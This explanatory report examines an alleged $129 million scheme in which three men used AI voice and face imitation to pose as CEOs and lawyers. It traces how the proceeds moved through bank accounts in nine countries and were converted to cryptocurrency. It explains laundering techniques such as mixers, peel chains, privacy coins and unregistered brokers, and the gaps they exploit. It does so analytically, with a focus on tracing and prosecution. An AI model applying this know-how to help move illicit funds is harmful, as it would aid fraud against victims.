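# Money laundering of proceeds in the $129 million AI impersonation fraud case

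## The case and the money at issue

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether the prosecution's evidence justifies charges. Prosecutors allege that the three men and others used artificial intelligence to imitate chief executives and lawyers, tricked company employees into wiring about $129 million to bank accounts around the world, and then laundered the money by converting it into cryptocurrency. The case is in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan.

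The indictment is an allegation, and the three men are presumed innocent unless a court convicts them. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, which could not determine whether Hazan had a lawyer. ABC News published the AP report as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026).

Almost everything public about the case comes from the prosecution. The main document is *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), a U.S. Department of Justice press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, the federal prosecutors for the district. Reporters who drew on the indictment added details, including the months in which the scheme allegedly ran and one attempted theft that failed. When five outlets print the same figure, they are repeating a single claim by prosecutors, so their agreement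 is not further evidence that the figure is right.

### The defendants

According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), Soall, 41, is from Marbella, Spain, and the United Kingdom; Hazan, 54, is from Israel; and Sheetrit, 42, is from Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* describes Soall as a dual Spanish-British national and Sheetrit as a dual Israeli-Emirati national, whereas Greig's *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (2026) calls Soall only Spanish.

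Prosecutors list aliases for two of the men: "Seba Clarke" and "Rocky Balboa" for Soall, and "Superman Cash", "Impossible Mission", "Fat Boy" and "Ron" for Hazan. Hazan also has a criminal record in the same city. In 2008 a federal court in Manhattan convicted him of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. (That was a different offence, nearly two decades ago, and it is not evidence that he committed this one.)

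According to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026), British company records name Hazan as a former director of Get Media Services, an information technology consultancy that existed from 2020 to 2021, and Sheetrit founded and runs a digital marketing firm, Over The Top SEO. The indictment charges the men but neither company.

The alleged scheme involved more people than the three defendants. Prosecutors refer to co-conspirators, whom they have not publicly named, and say that the money went to the defendants and others involved. They allege that Soall mainly played the false lawyer, while Hazan and Sheetrit mainly laundered the money. Even if all three defendants appeared in a New York court, some of the people who allegedly received the money might still be at large.

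The press release dates the scheme only to "between 2024 and 2026". ABC News, citing the indictment, gives a narrower period of July 2024 to February 2026, which fits the Associated Press description of a scheme lasting more than a year and a half.

### How the employees came to pay

According to the Associated Press report on ABC News, the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would get an email, apparently from the CEO, asking for help with a confidential financial transaction. Some messages came through electronic signature services such as DocuSign, which companies use for real contracts. The group then followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the CEO's voice and sometimes the CEO's face. Greig describes the targets as lower-level employees, and Edelson describes them as employees with authority to transfer large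 sums. Both can be true, since a fairly junior accounting employee may well have that authority.

The false CEO told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international law firm who were supposedly working on the same deal. A second member of the group then posed as one of those lawyers and told the employee where to wire the money. *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (McClallen, 2026) reproduces the prosecutors' explanation that the lawyers made the sham transaction more believable. An employee who doubted the CEO could now get confirmation from an outside professional, but it was worthless because the false CEO had supplied the contact. Secrecy kept the employee from asking a colleague, which would have been a better check. Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", and Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI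 to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports that it included language meant to persuade employees not to discuss the matter at work.

In their press release, prosecutors write "super intelligence", or "SI", and never "artificial intelligence". News reports mostly say AI, and some replace "SI" with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" when they report the words of the U.S. Attorney, Jamie McDonald. The prosecutors' term probably comes from an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directs all executive departments and agencies, which include the Justice Department, to use the new term. Giella notes that "superintelligence" elsewhere typically means a hypothetical intellect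 that goes beyond human abilities. Prosecutors describe the imitation of voices and faces, which does not require such an intellect, and they have not said which products did the imitating or how.

### Where the laundering starts

One failed attempt shows where the fraud stops and the laundering begins. Edelson reports that in October 2024 an employee of a major New York investment firm got a message that seemed to come from the CEO. It began, "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on," and said the companies involved required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee contacted the lawyer, believed the story and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped the payment.

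The deception had worked completely, but the group received no payment, so there were no *proceeds*, the legal term for money or property obtained from a crime. In this case the proceeds are the sums that the victim companies wired. *Money laundering* requires proceeds because it means dealing with money from a crime, here to hide its source, ownership or control.

The payments that went through were *wire transfers*. In a wire transfer, a customer electronically instructs their bank to take money out of their account, and the recipient's bank adds it to the recipient's account. Other banks sometimes pass the payment along in between. In a fraud of this type, the victim's bank gets a genuine instruction from a person entitled to give it, so it has much less reason to be suspicious than if a stranger had broken into the account. Once the money arrives, whoever controls the receiving account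 can usually send it on quickly.

*Cryptocurrency* is digital money that exists as entries in a shared record kept by a network of computers rather than a bank. The holder controls it with a secret key, similar to a very long password, and can send it to anyone in the world without a bank's permission. The record of transfers is usually public and shows the addresses that sent and received the money, but not the names of the people behind them.

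In the alleged scheme, a victim company's bank wired the money to a *receiving account*, the bank account where the transfer first arrived, in one of nine countries. Members of the group controlled that account and exchanged the money for cryptocurrency, a step known as *conversion*. Prosecutors say they did so to conceal where the money came from and who owned and controlled it. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) reports that the conspirators then split it among themselves. In this account, AI was used only to deceive the employee into sending the wire. The rest of the alleged scheme depended on bank accounts and on people willing to move money through them.

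### The sums

The press release gives two different totals. The headline has $129 million, but the opening paragraph describes a scheme to defraud companies of "more than $100 million". Further down, the prosecutors put the amount stolen at "more than $129 million", and McDonald is quoted as saying "approximately $129 million". These figures do not contradict each other, and the simplest reading is that the opening uses a round number, though the prosecutors do not explain the difference. It has caused some confusion in the coverage. Greig's headline has the lower figure, and McClallen's article opens with "more than $120 million", which matches neither total.

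The prosecutors give an exact loss for six victims and identify each company only by its business and location. The shares in the last column assume a total of exactly $129 million.

| Victim company | Alleged loss | Share of $129 million |
|---|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 | 9.0% |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 | 4.1% |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 | 3.7% |
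| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 | 3.6% |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 | 2.3% |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 | 2.1% |
| **All six** | **$31,943,796** | **24.8%** |
| Remainder | about $97.1 million | 75.2% |

The six losses make up about a quarter of the alleged total, and the release describes no victim for the other $97 million or so. Bot Mutiny also added up the losses and concluded that the release leaves most of the money without an itemised source. Nobody outside the case can therefore check the total by adding up its parts, but that does not make the $97 million doubtful. The prosecutors introduce the six with the word "including", which presents them as examples, and the investigators presumably have a longer list.

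The six victims lost an average of $5.3 million each. If the other victims lost about as much, there would be roughly eighteen of them. There would be about thirty-six if each lost as little as the Rhode Island bank, and eight or nine if each lost as much as the British company. These estimates are rough, because prosecutors may have picked the six for their size, for the strength of the evidence or because hospitals make sympathetic victims. Still, the estimates suggest that the scheme usually failed, since two dozen successes among "thousands" of targets is a rate of around one in a hundred, or lower. The alleged takings came from a small number of very large payments.

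That matters for the laundering too. Over the twenty months from July 2024 to February 2026, $129 million comes to about $6.5 million a month. An even flow is unlikely, however. If the six are any guide, the money arrived in lumps of several million dollars, and each lump needed an account that could receive it without the bank's asking too many questions. (A published loss may also be the sum of several wires to one or more accounts. The figures alone do not settle that.)

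The total could grow, because the FBI has asked other companies that may have been victims to come forward. It is also unclear how much of the money is gone. The published figures are for what the group allegedly took, and, as Bot Mutiny points out, the release does not cover whether anyone has recovered any of it. A company whose bank recalled half of a payment would have lost less than the amount in the table.

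### Arrests and extradition

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, police arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June 2026, Hazan in Spain on 5 August, and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September. The Jerusalem Post gives 17 July for Soall's arrest and 7 September for Hazan's. The latter appears to be a copying error, since it is the date of Sheetrit's arrest. This report uses the department's dates.

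The FBI's New York field office ran the investigation with help from Spain's National Police and Britain's National Crime Agency, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *3 charged in $129 million scheme using AI to impersonate executives* (2026).

Prosecutors often ask a court to keep an indictment secret until the police have found the people it names, so that they don't flee. In this case, the public announcement came 141 days after the first arrest and 59 days after the last. But it is hard to hide an arrest from a person's associates. Anyone in the group who still held some of the cryptocurrency and noticed in June that Soall had disappeared had more than four months to move it before the case became public. It is not known whether anyone did, or whether investigators secured it first.

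When the case became public, all three men were still awaiting extradition to the United States, Soall and Hazan from Spain and Sheetrit from the United Kingdom. The requests go through two legal systems, so their outcomes could differ. NJTODAY.NEWS still described all three extraditions as pending on 11 November, but its report relies on the prosecutors' announcement from six days earlier, so the outlet may not have checked their status again.

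A court hearing an extradition request decides whether the request meets the legal conditions for handing the person over, not whether the person is guilty. With appeals, this can take many months. A federal trial in New York cannot begin until the defendant is there, and until then the defence has no opportunity to cross-examine witnesses about bank records or dispute who owned a particular cryptocurrency wallet.

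## The bank accounts in nine countries

Prosecutors allege that the victim companies wired money to bank accounts in Austria, China, Greece, Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Bot Mutiny and NJTODAY.NEWS both repeat the full list from the prosecutors' press release.

Other outlets shorten the list of countries. Greig places the accounts "across the U.S., Europe, the UAE and China", which leaves out Singapore. The Jerusalem Post names seven "other countries" and leaves out Greece and the United States. Omitting the United States is more misleading, because it suggests that all the money went abroad. Five of the six victims that prosecutors describe are American companies, so some of the wires may never have crossed a border. American investigators can get records from a bank in their own country without a foreign government's help.

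The reports also differ on who controlled the accounts. Greig writes that the three defendants did, while The Jerusalem Post attributes control to "additional, unidentified co-conspirators". McClallen, whose article follows the press release closely, uses the phrase "members of the conspiracy", which covers both. A person can also control an account that a bank opened in someone else's name, so the list of countries is poor evidence of where anyone in the group lived. It includes Spain and the Emirates, where two of the defendants have ties, but not Israel or the United Kingdom, where the defendants also have ties.

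### Two readings of the list

"Accounts in nine countries" could describe two different routes. Different victims' wires may have gone to different countries, with one company's money going to Portugal, for example, and another's to Singapore. Or the same money may have passed through several countries in turn, for example from Portugal to the Emirates and then to China, before anyone bought cryptocurrency with it. Investigators call this second pattern *layering*, and each extra transfer adds another bank's records to the trail they have to follow to link the money to the crime.

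The published wording favours the first reading. In McClallen's version, the false lawyer told the employee to wire the money to "a particular bank account". The Jerusalem Post attaches the foreign countries to that same instruction, which makes them the places where the employees sent the money. Bot Mutiny reports that the wires went to the nine countries and that conversion followed once the money had arrived. None of these reports mentions a transfer from one of the nine countries to another. (All three paraphrase the same press release.)

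The Department of Justice's *19 people indicted following investigations international fraud and money laundering* describes an older case in which company employees also allegedly wired money to accounts that a criminal group controlled. The scheme allegedly ran from January 2014 to March 2015 and involved more than $10 million and six companies from Germany, Spain, Finland and Portugal. Prosecutors alleged that the group quickly wired the money on to accounts in China and elsewhere, and that the money eventually reached co-conspirators in Europe and other places. The 2026 reports describe no such onward transfers. That is some evidence against layering through the banks, but not very strong, since a press release is a summary and prosecutors may have left the transfers out.

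A victim's bank keeps a record of the account to which it sent the wire, so investigators could have listed the money's first destinations without records from foreign banks. They would have needed those records to list any later stops. The nine countries are therefore probably the first destinations, at least in what prosecutors have alleged so far. Some of the money may also have made a second or third stop.

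If each victim's money went to one country and was converted there, investigators would lose the trail of only that victim's money if a bank in that country didn't cooperate. But if all the money passed through the same chain of countries, one missing set of records could break the trail for every victim.

### How a cross-border wire travels

Suppose a company in Ohio wires $5 million to an account in Slovakia. (The example is invented. Prosecutors have not said which victim's money went where.)

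An employee logs in to the bank's payment system and enters the amount, the payee's name and account number, and a code that identifies the payee's bank. At many companies a second employee has to approve the payment. The Ohio bank checks that the login is genuine, that the user has authority to send that much and that the account holds enough money. It also compares the names with lists of people and companies under sanctions, and its software may compare the payment with the company's earlier ones. Then it takes the $5 million out of the company's account. The bank knows much more about its customer than about the payee, for whom it has little beyond a name and an account number at a foreign bank.

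Next, the Ohio bank sends a payment instruction, usually through Swift, a messaging network that banks own jointly. Swift carries only the instruction, and the money moves through changes in the balances that banks hold with one another. A mid-sized American bank and a Slovak bank probably hold no accounts with each other, so they need a *correspondent bank* to pass the payment between them. If one correspondent serves both banks, it lowers the Ohio bank's balance by $5 million and raises the Slovak bank's balance by the same amount. Otherwise, the payment goes through two or more correspondents.

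A correspondent bank normally sees the names of the payer, the payee and their banks. But neither the payer nor the payee is its customer, so it cannot tell whether the Ohio company often buys things in Slovakia. It processes most payments automatically and checks mainly for sanctions and missing information.

The Slovak bank then matches the instruction to an account and credits the money, perhaps after exchanging the dollars for euros. It knows little about the company in Ohio, but it has the account holder's identity documents, stated business and past balances, so it is the best-placed bank to notice that a nearly empty account has just received $5 million from an unfamiliar American company. It is also the first bank to see where the money goes next.

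The recipient can move the money as soon as the Slovak bank makes it available. This may take minutes or several business days from the original instruction, depending on the number of correspondent banks, the time zones and whether any bank pauses the payment to ask questions. A bank can hold the payment fairly easily until then, but afterwards the money may already be gone and the wire is much harder to recall.

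A wire within the United States is simpler because the two banks can settle through a domestic payment system, without a foreign correspondent bank. The money often arrives the same day, which gives a deceived company less time to notice the fraud.

### Why the sending bank sees nothing wrong

Many of a bank's fraud controls are meant to catch intruders by looking for signs such as a login from an unfamiliar computer or an attempt to exceed a user's payment limit. In the alleged scheme, the deceived employee would have logged in as usual and stayed within their limit, so those controls would have found nothing suspicious.

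The payment might still look odd because it is large and goes to a new payee, often abroad, but the cover story of an acquisition explains all of this. A company buying another does send large sums to payees it has never paid before. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026), citing the indictment, reports that fraudsters using the "Lawyer Call" script told the employee that the company being acquired was publicly listed, so confidentiality was especially important. If the bank phones to check, it will probably reach the deceived employee, who will sincerely confirm the payment.

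Brinsa adds that the group generally used the names of real attorneys at real firms, often among the fifty largest in the world, so looking up the lawyer would have reassured an employee or a bank officer. The fraudsters could imitate a CEO's face and use a real lawyer's name, but they had to supply the details of a receiving account that they controlled. Brinsa recommends that someone who was not on the call confirm the account using information that the callers did not provide.

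The October 2024 attempt failed because the company's back office stopped the $2.85 million wire after the employee had approved it. Brinsa notes that the indictment does not include the reason. Knowing it would help other companies choose a safeguard, since a name that didn't match, a country on a watch list and a routine call to the CEO's office would each suggest a different one. About a month later, prosecutors allege, the same method succeeded against the Rhode Island bank. If that bank sent the wire through its own systems, no separate sending bank could have questioned the payment.

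### What nine legal systems do to the trail

The most immediate difficulty is the time difference. The table gives the local time in each country at 3 p.m. on a winter Friday in New York, and the currency its banks mainly use.

| Country | Currency | Local time |
|---|---|---|
| United States (New York) | US dollar | Friday, 3 p.m. |
| Portugal | euro | Friday, 8 p.m. |
| Spain | euro | Friday, 9 p.m. |
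| Austria | euro | Friday, 9 p.m. |
| Slovakia | euro | Friday, 9 p.m. |
| Greece | euro | Friday, 10 p.m. |
| United Arab Emirates | dirham | Saturday, midnight |
| Singapore | Singapore dollar | Saturday, 4 a.m. |
| China | yuan | Saturday, 4 a.m. |

A company that discovers the fraud at that hour can reach its own bank, but regular bank offices in the eight foreign countries have closed for the weekend. Large banks often have fraud teams that work around the clock, but a small bank may not, and whoever answers the phone there may not speak English or have the authority to block an account.

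Bank secrecy rules slow the investigation. A bank generally needs a legal basis in its own country before it can give a customer's records to a foreign company or police force. Each country decides what a request must contain and who has to approve it. Investigators in New York who want account records from all eight foreign countries therefore have to make separate requests, in several languages, and wait for answers that arrive at different times.

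Spreading the accounts across countries also hides the pattern. If a single bank had received two dozen multi-million-dollar wires from unconnected companies, someone there would very likely have asked questions. Two dozen is a rough estimate of the number of successful frauds, and it averages fewer than three per country across nine countries. Banks report suspicious payments to their own country's financial intelligence unit, so each unit might have received one or two reports that looked unrelated to anything else. These units can share information across borders, but someone first has to suspect that a report is relevant to another country.

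The arrangement is also risky for the launderers. They need someone in control of an account in every country, and each additional person could keep the money, get caught or talk to the police. Using more countries also gives more police forces a reason to act. In 2020 the Department of Justice's *Officials announce international operation targeting transnational criminal organization* described a case against QQAAZZ, a network accused of laundering money that cybercriminals had stolen. Police searched more than forty houses in Latvia, Bulgaria, the United Kingdom, Spain and Italy. Authorities charged twenty people in total and began prosecutions in the United States, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. Authorities can therefore still prosecute the people at the end of a payment trail through many countries, although the trail is slow and expensive to follow.

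### The five euro-area countries

Spain, Portugal, Greece, Austria and Slovakia are less separate than the other four countries because they all belong to the European Union and use the euro.

Euro transfers between the five countries follow one set of standards, and an instant transfer arrives within ten seconds at any hour. Banks in the euro area have had to accept instant transfers since January 2025 and to let customers send them since October 2025. If the group moved money between these countries, instant transfers would have made this faster. However, the standard limit was €100,000 per instant transfer until October 2025, so for most of the alleged scheme, moving several million this way would have taken dozens of transfers.

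Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a euro transfer. This check would probably have done little to protect the known victims, because the rule covers euro transfers within the EU and all six companies in the press release are American or British. The rule also took effect only about four months before the alleged scheme ended, and a name check cannot catch a fraudster who gives the account's true name and a plausible reason to send money there.

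Since December 2020, an EU regulation has required participating countries to carry out each other's freezing orders unless one of a short list of grounds for refusal applies. In urgent cases, the receiving country has 48 hours to decide whether to recognise the order and another 48 to begin carrying it out. Spain, Portugal, Greece, Austria and Slovakia all take part, so a single Spanish case could have led to quick freezes in the other four. Spain's National Police helped with the investigation, so Spanish authorities knew about the case at some stage, but nobody has said publicly whether they issued such an order.

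An American court order can't be used this way in the five EU countries. American prosecutors have to ask each country for help or persuade one of them to open its own case. If one does, its freezing orders can reach accounts in the other four, so the number of separate legal systems involved in freezing the money is closer to five than nine: the United States, the Emirates, Singapore, China and the EU members as a group.

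### What prosecutors have not disclosed

Public reports on the case do not name any of the banks or account holders. They also do not explain how the accounts were opened, how much money went to each country or how long it stayed there. The average is about $14.3 million per country, but there is no reason to expect an even split. Perhaps most of the money went to two or three countries and the other countries received one wire each.

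How long the money stayed in each account would be the most informative of these facts. If it stayed for three days, the victim might have saved it by calling promptly, and it would be fair to ask why the receiving bank did nothing. Hardly any victim could have reacted in time if it left within twenty minutes.

The number of accounts is also unknown. The list of nine countries implies at least nine, but there were probably more. Once a victim reports a fraud, its bank can warn the bank that received the wire, so reusing an account for the next victim is risky. If each fraud used a new account, there would be about two dozen, and more if some victims sent several wires.

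Launderers generally use accounts that people open in their own names and hand over, accounts opened with stolen identities, and accounts of *shell companies*, which exist on paper but do little or no real business. Payments of several million dollars for a supposed corporate deal seem most likely to have gone to company accounts, since a transfer to a private person's account would look strange to the employee and to both banks. This is a guess based on the size of the payments, and prosecutors have not confirmed it.

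Federal prosecutors gave more detail in another New York case, announced in July 2026, against Zhuoying Chen and Haojie Zhang. SC Media's *2 charged in New York for laundering $43 million from investment scams* (2026) reports that the two allegedly ran a network of more than a dozen people in Queens and Brooklyn between 2020 and 2022. The network allegedly used about 140 bank accounts and 45 shell companies and transferred at least $43 million to China. Law360's *Feds Say NYC Duo Laundered $43M In 'Pig-Butchering' Funds* describes the pair as Chinese nationals and alleged top members of a network in the US and China. In pig-butchering, criminals befriend someone online, win their trust over time and talk them into a fake investment.

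That works out to about three accounts per shell company and roughly $307,000 per account. At the same rate, $129 million would need about 420 accounts. It is unlikely that the group in the impersonation case had anything like that many. The investment scams took money from individuals, whose payments are usually much smaller than a company's, so the launderers had many more deposits to handle. The impersonation scheme, with its few very large wires, would have needed fewer accounts. (The $43 million is also a minimum, and it counts only what went to China, so the real amount per account may have been higher.)

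Prosecutors may have given less detail about the accounts in the impersonation case because they are still waiting for some of the records. The scheme allegedly continued until February 2026, nine months before they made the case public, and eight of its nine countries are foreign. In the Chen and Zhang case, investigators had about four years between the end of the scheme and the charges, and they could get the records at home if the accounts were mostly at American banks, as the network's base in New York suggests. Alternatively, prosecutors may already have the records in the impersonation case and see no need to publish them yet. Brinsa cites the indictment as a superseding one, meaning that it replaced an earlier version, and prosecutors could add the missing details by revising it again.

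## The conversion into cryptocurrency

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the press release, the alleged purpose of converting the victims' money into cryptocurrency was to conceal its source, ownership and control. The Associated Press report on ABC News mentions only its source, and The Jerusalem Post mentions only its origin and ownership. The longer wording closely matches the federal money laundering statute, so prosecutors probably chose it to fit the charge. The wording does not describe any particular method.

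Both the Associated Press and The Jerusalem Post report that the money was divided after it was converted into cryptocurrency. If that is right, somebody held the victims' money as cryptocurrency, at least briefly, before the others got their shares. Paying out those shares may have left a public record of transfers from one wallet to several others, unless the group paid them in cash.

Hazan allegedly claimed long experience of this work. In a boast that Bot Mutiny takes from the press release, he dated his start in money laundering to 1994, put his total for the latest three years at more than $400 million, and called himself "number one all over the world" among professionals. Greig runs the first two claims together as $400 million since 1994, which would be a far slower business. A professional launderer has an obvious reason to exaggerate. But if the three-year figure is roughly right,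 the $129 million could account for at most a third of it, and Hazan's wallets may also have held money from other people's crimes. (Cryptocurrency has existed only since 2009, so he must have used other methods for the first fifteen years of the career he claimed.)

### How a conversion works

Converting money into cryptocurrency means buying the cryptocurrency from a seller with money from a bank account. Suppose the $5 million from the invented company in Ohio has reached the account in Slovakia, and the account holder spends all of it on cryptocurrency. The $5 million stays in the banking system but moves to the bank account of the seller, who may know nothing about the fraud. The account holder now has cryptocurrency worth $5 million minus the seller's fee.

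The buyer needs a *wallet*, which is software or a small device that stores the secret keys for spending cryptocurrency. The coins stay on the network's shared record, called the *blockchain* because computers add transfers in batches, or blocks, and link each block to the one before. An *address* on the blockchain is a long string of letters and digits that works like an account number, and anyone can create a new one in a moment.

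Most buyers use an *exchange*, a business that runs a market where customers trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An *over-the-counter broker* sells directly to a customer at a price they agree on. Legitimate investors use brokers for very large purchases because a big order on an exchange can push the price up. Several million dollars would hardly move the price of a major cryptocurrency, since traders exchange tens of billions of dollars' worth on an ordinary day. The group would not have needed a broker to find enough cryptocurrency, so a broker would have been attractive mainly for asking fewer questions.

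The buyer also has to choose a coin. Bitcoin's price can move by several per cent in a day, which is inconvenient for people who plan to divide the money later. The issuer of a *stablecoin* tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one US dollar, by holding reserves and promising to redeem each coin at that value.

If the buyer uses an exchange and then moves the coins to a private wallet, the conversion leaves traces in three separate records.

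| Record | Names in it | Movements in it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving bank's records | The account holder | The victim's wire coming in, and a payment going out to the exchange |
| Exchange's records | The exchange's customer | The bank payment coming in, and cryptocurrency going out to an address |
| Blockchain | None | Cryptocurrency going from the exchange to that address, and every later transfer |

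The purchase usually does not appear on the blockchain. An exchange keeps its customers' coins together and tracks who owns what in its own books, so the blockchain records a transaction only when a customer moves coins out. Only the exchange's records therefore contain both the bank payment and the wallet address. Without them, an investigator has to look for a withdrawal that roughly matches the payment in size and timing, which is much weaker evidence.

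### What a blockchain hides and exposes

Converting the money into cryptocurrency hides the names of those involved. Once the cryptocurrency is in a private wallet, no bank checks a payment or asks what it is for.

Most blockchains keep a permanent public record of transactions. Anyone with an internet connection can look up an address and see how much it received, when, and where the cryptocurrency went next. If the group had moved the money through a chain of bank accounts instead, investigators would have needed records from each bank, under each country's secrecy rules, to trace it. Those banks could have named the account holders, but there may be nobody who can tell investigators who controls a blockchain address.

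Cryptocurrency transfers pose a long-term risk to a launderer because nobody can delete the record of them, and the person who used an address may be identified later. Police may seize a phone that holds the keys to the address, or an exchange may identify the customer who used it. All the transfers at that address then become evidence about a known person, including those from years earlier.

Some cryptocurrencies, such as Monero, hide transaction amounts and addresses from outsiders. It is not known whether the group used one.

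### Identity checks and the travel rule

Governments have tried to connect cryptocurrency addresses with names by regulating the businesses where people buy and sell it. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects countries to make exchanges and brokers identify their customers, as banks do. A company opening an account normally has to supply its registration papers and name the people who own or control it. The exchange may also ask where a large deposit came from.

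The *travel rule* covers transfers between such businesses. When a customer sends cryptocurrency from one exchange to another, the sending exchange must pass on identifying details of both the sender and the recipient. Banks have followed a similar rule for wire transfers since the 1990s. The task force extended it to cryptocurrency businesses in 2019, and countries have adopted it at different speeds.

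In the United States the rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. The European Union has applied its own version, with no minimum amount, since 30 December 2024, so it was in force in five of the nine countries for about the last fourteen months of the alleged scheme. The EU version also requires an exchange to assess whether a customer who withdraws more than €1,000 to a private wallet, one that no business manages, owns or controls that wallet. Since the last transition periods ended in July 2026, cryptocurrency businesses have generally needed an EU licence to serve customers in the EU. During the alleged scheme, some could still operate under older national rules.

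Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also license exchanges and have travel rules, but China has banned cryptocurrency exchange services since 2021. NJTODAY.NEWS lists China among the places where the money went before conversion. If all of it was later turned into cryptocurrency, then either someone in China sold the coins illegally or the money first moved to another country through an extra bank transfer that the published accounts leave out.

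These rules have a large gap because a transfer between private wallets does not involve a business that must collect the names. The rules mainly help investigators at the points where people buy or sell cryptocurrency.

### Is converted money untraceable?

People often describe cryptocurrency as untraceable. How true that is depends heavily on who sold it and which coin they sold.

If the group used a regulated exchange, the claim is mostly wrong. The exchange would have had a customer's name, the bank payment and the address it sent the coins to, and would have had to hand these over under a valid legal order. The conversion would then have lengthened the trail without breaking it. However, an identity check only establishes who opened an account, and a recruit with genuine documents can pass it while somebody else gives the orders. Investigators would still learn the address, but the name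 might belong to a junior helper who had never met the defendants.

Purchases through an unregistered broker are much harder to trace, because the broker may not have asked for identity documents or kept a reliable record of which coins went to whom. Investigators could follow the bank payment to the broker's account and find out how much the buyer spent, yet never learn which address received the cryptocurrency. They might have to rely on seized messages or the broker's testimony.

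Brokers have a strong reason to cooperate once police catch them, because they can face long prison sentences. Law360's *Crypto Broker Gets 13-Year Stretch For Laundering Drug Money* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced a Colombia-based cryptocurrency broker to more than 13 years in prison. The broker had admitted laundering $14.5 million worth of Tether, a stablecoin, in connection with drug deals. That is about a ninth of the sum in the impersonation case. Because this was a drug case, the sentence is only a rough guide to what a broker for fraudsters would face.

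When money is converted into a stablecoin, the company that issues the coin can still intervene. The issuer controls the program that records who holds its coins, and the major issuers have built in a way to block an address. Coins at a blocked address remain visible, but the holder can no longer send them. Tether, which issues the stablecoin of the same name, has blocked billions of dollars' worth, often at the request of police. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can block it this way. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law that takes effect no later than January 2027, will require the issuers it covers to be technically able to block coins when they receive a lawful order.

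To have a stablecoin address blocked, investigators need the address and enough evidence to persuade the issuer or a court, but they do not need to know who controls it. They also need to act quickly, because the holder may exchange the stablecoins for an asset that nobody can block.

An issuer's own identity checks would probably have been less useful in this case. Silverman (2026), in *Crypto giant Tether promised careful vetting*, used financial records obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists to examine Tether's early customers. Some of them later faced accusations or sanctions over money laundering and other financial crimes, though this does not prove that Tether should have turned them away at the time. Even perfect vetting would cover only customers who deal directly with the issuer, and most people get their stablecoins from an exchange, a broker or another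 holder. If the group used Tether's coin, its members may well never have dealt with the company.

The money would be hardest to trace if the group bought a privacy coin such as Monero from an unregistered broker, and easiest if it bought a stablecoin from a regulated exchange. No public information indicates which of these is closer to what happened.

### The $263 million case in Washington

Prosecutors in Washington, D.C., gave far more detail about the laundering in another case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional 12 Defendants Charged in RICO Conspiracy* (2025), a group that grew out of friendships on online gaming platforms stole more than $263 million in cryptocurrency. (RICO is a federal law against organised crime.) The group allegedly operated from at least October 2023 until March 2025. Its callers told victims that hackers were attacking their accounts and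 offered to help secure them. On 18 August 2024, the group allegedly took more than 4,100 bitcoins, then worth over $230 million, from one person in Washington.

According to the indictment, the group sent cryptocurrency through *mixers*, services that pool many users' coins and pay them out again so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. It also allegedly used *peel chains*, in which someone moves a large sum through a series of addresses and splits off a small part at each one, and *pass-through wallets*, which hold coins only briefly. Members allegedly hid their identities with virtual private networks, which disguise where an internet connection comes from. Four defendants allegedly exchanged cryptocurrency for cash without a licence, registered exotic cars in the names of shell companies, and mailed bundles of cash hidden inside stuffed toys.

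Prosecutors now target mixers as well as the criminals who use them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Cryptocurrency Mixers Charged with Money Laundering* announced charges against three men over two mixers, Blender.io and Sinbad.io. Prosecutors alleged that criminals around the world used the services to launder money from ransomware and cryptocurrency thefts.

The Washington group began with stolen cryptocurrency and wanted money it could spend. The theft took place on the blockchain, so the trail began at an address the victim knew. In the New York case, the impersonation group allegedly did the reverse, converting money in bank accounts into cryptocurrency. Investigators there have to find the point where someone bought the cryptocurrency before they can trace it on the blockchain.

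The Washington group's precautions did not protect it for long. Prosecutors first charged the alleged organiser, Malone Lam, on 19 September 2024, 32 days after the largest theft. The Block's *22-year-old pleads guilty to money laundering for $263 million crypto syndicate* reports a later conviction, and TRM Labs' *Blockchain Legal Library*, an index of court documents, dates the announcement of a guilty plea in the case to 8 December 2025. The case is good evidence that a long series of laundering steps can fail. But this group was also unusually conspicuous, and more careful launderers might have lasted longer. It allegedly spent up to $500,000 an evening in nightclubs and bought at least 28 exotic cars, which gave investigators plenty of leads besides the blockchain.

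### Missing details in the New York case

The published accounts of the impersonation case do not describe any comparable steps, such as mixers or peel chains, and they do not identify the coin, the seller or any wallet.

The choice of coin affects how much the proceeds are worth now. The Block valued the bitcoins in the Washington case at $263 million at the time of the theft and $371 million when it published its article, a rise of 41 per cent. The rise was probably larger, because the Justice Department values those bitcoins at just over $230 million and gives $263 million as the total for all the thefts. If the impersonation group bought bitcoin and kept it, its holdings could be worth far more or far less than the victims lost. Stablecoins would have kept roughly the same value.

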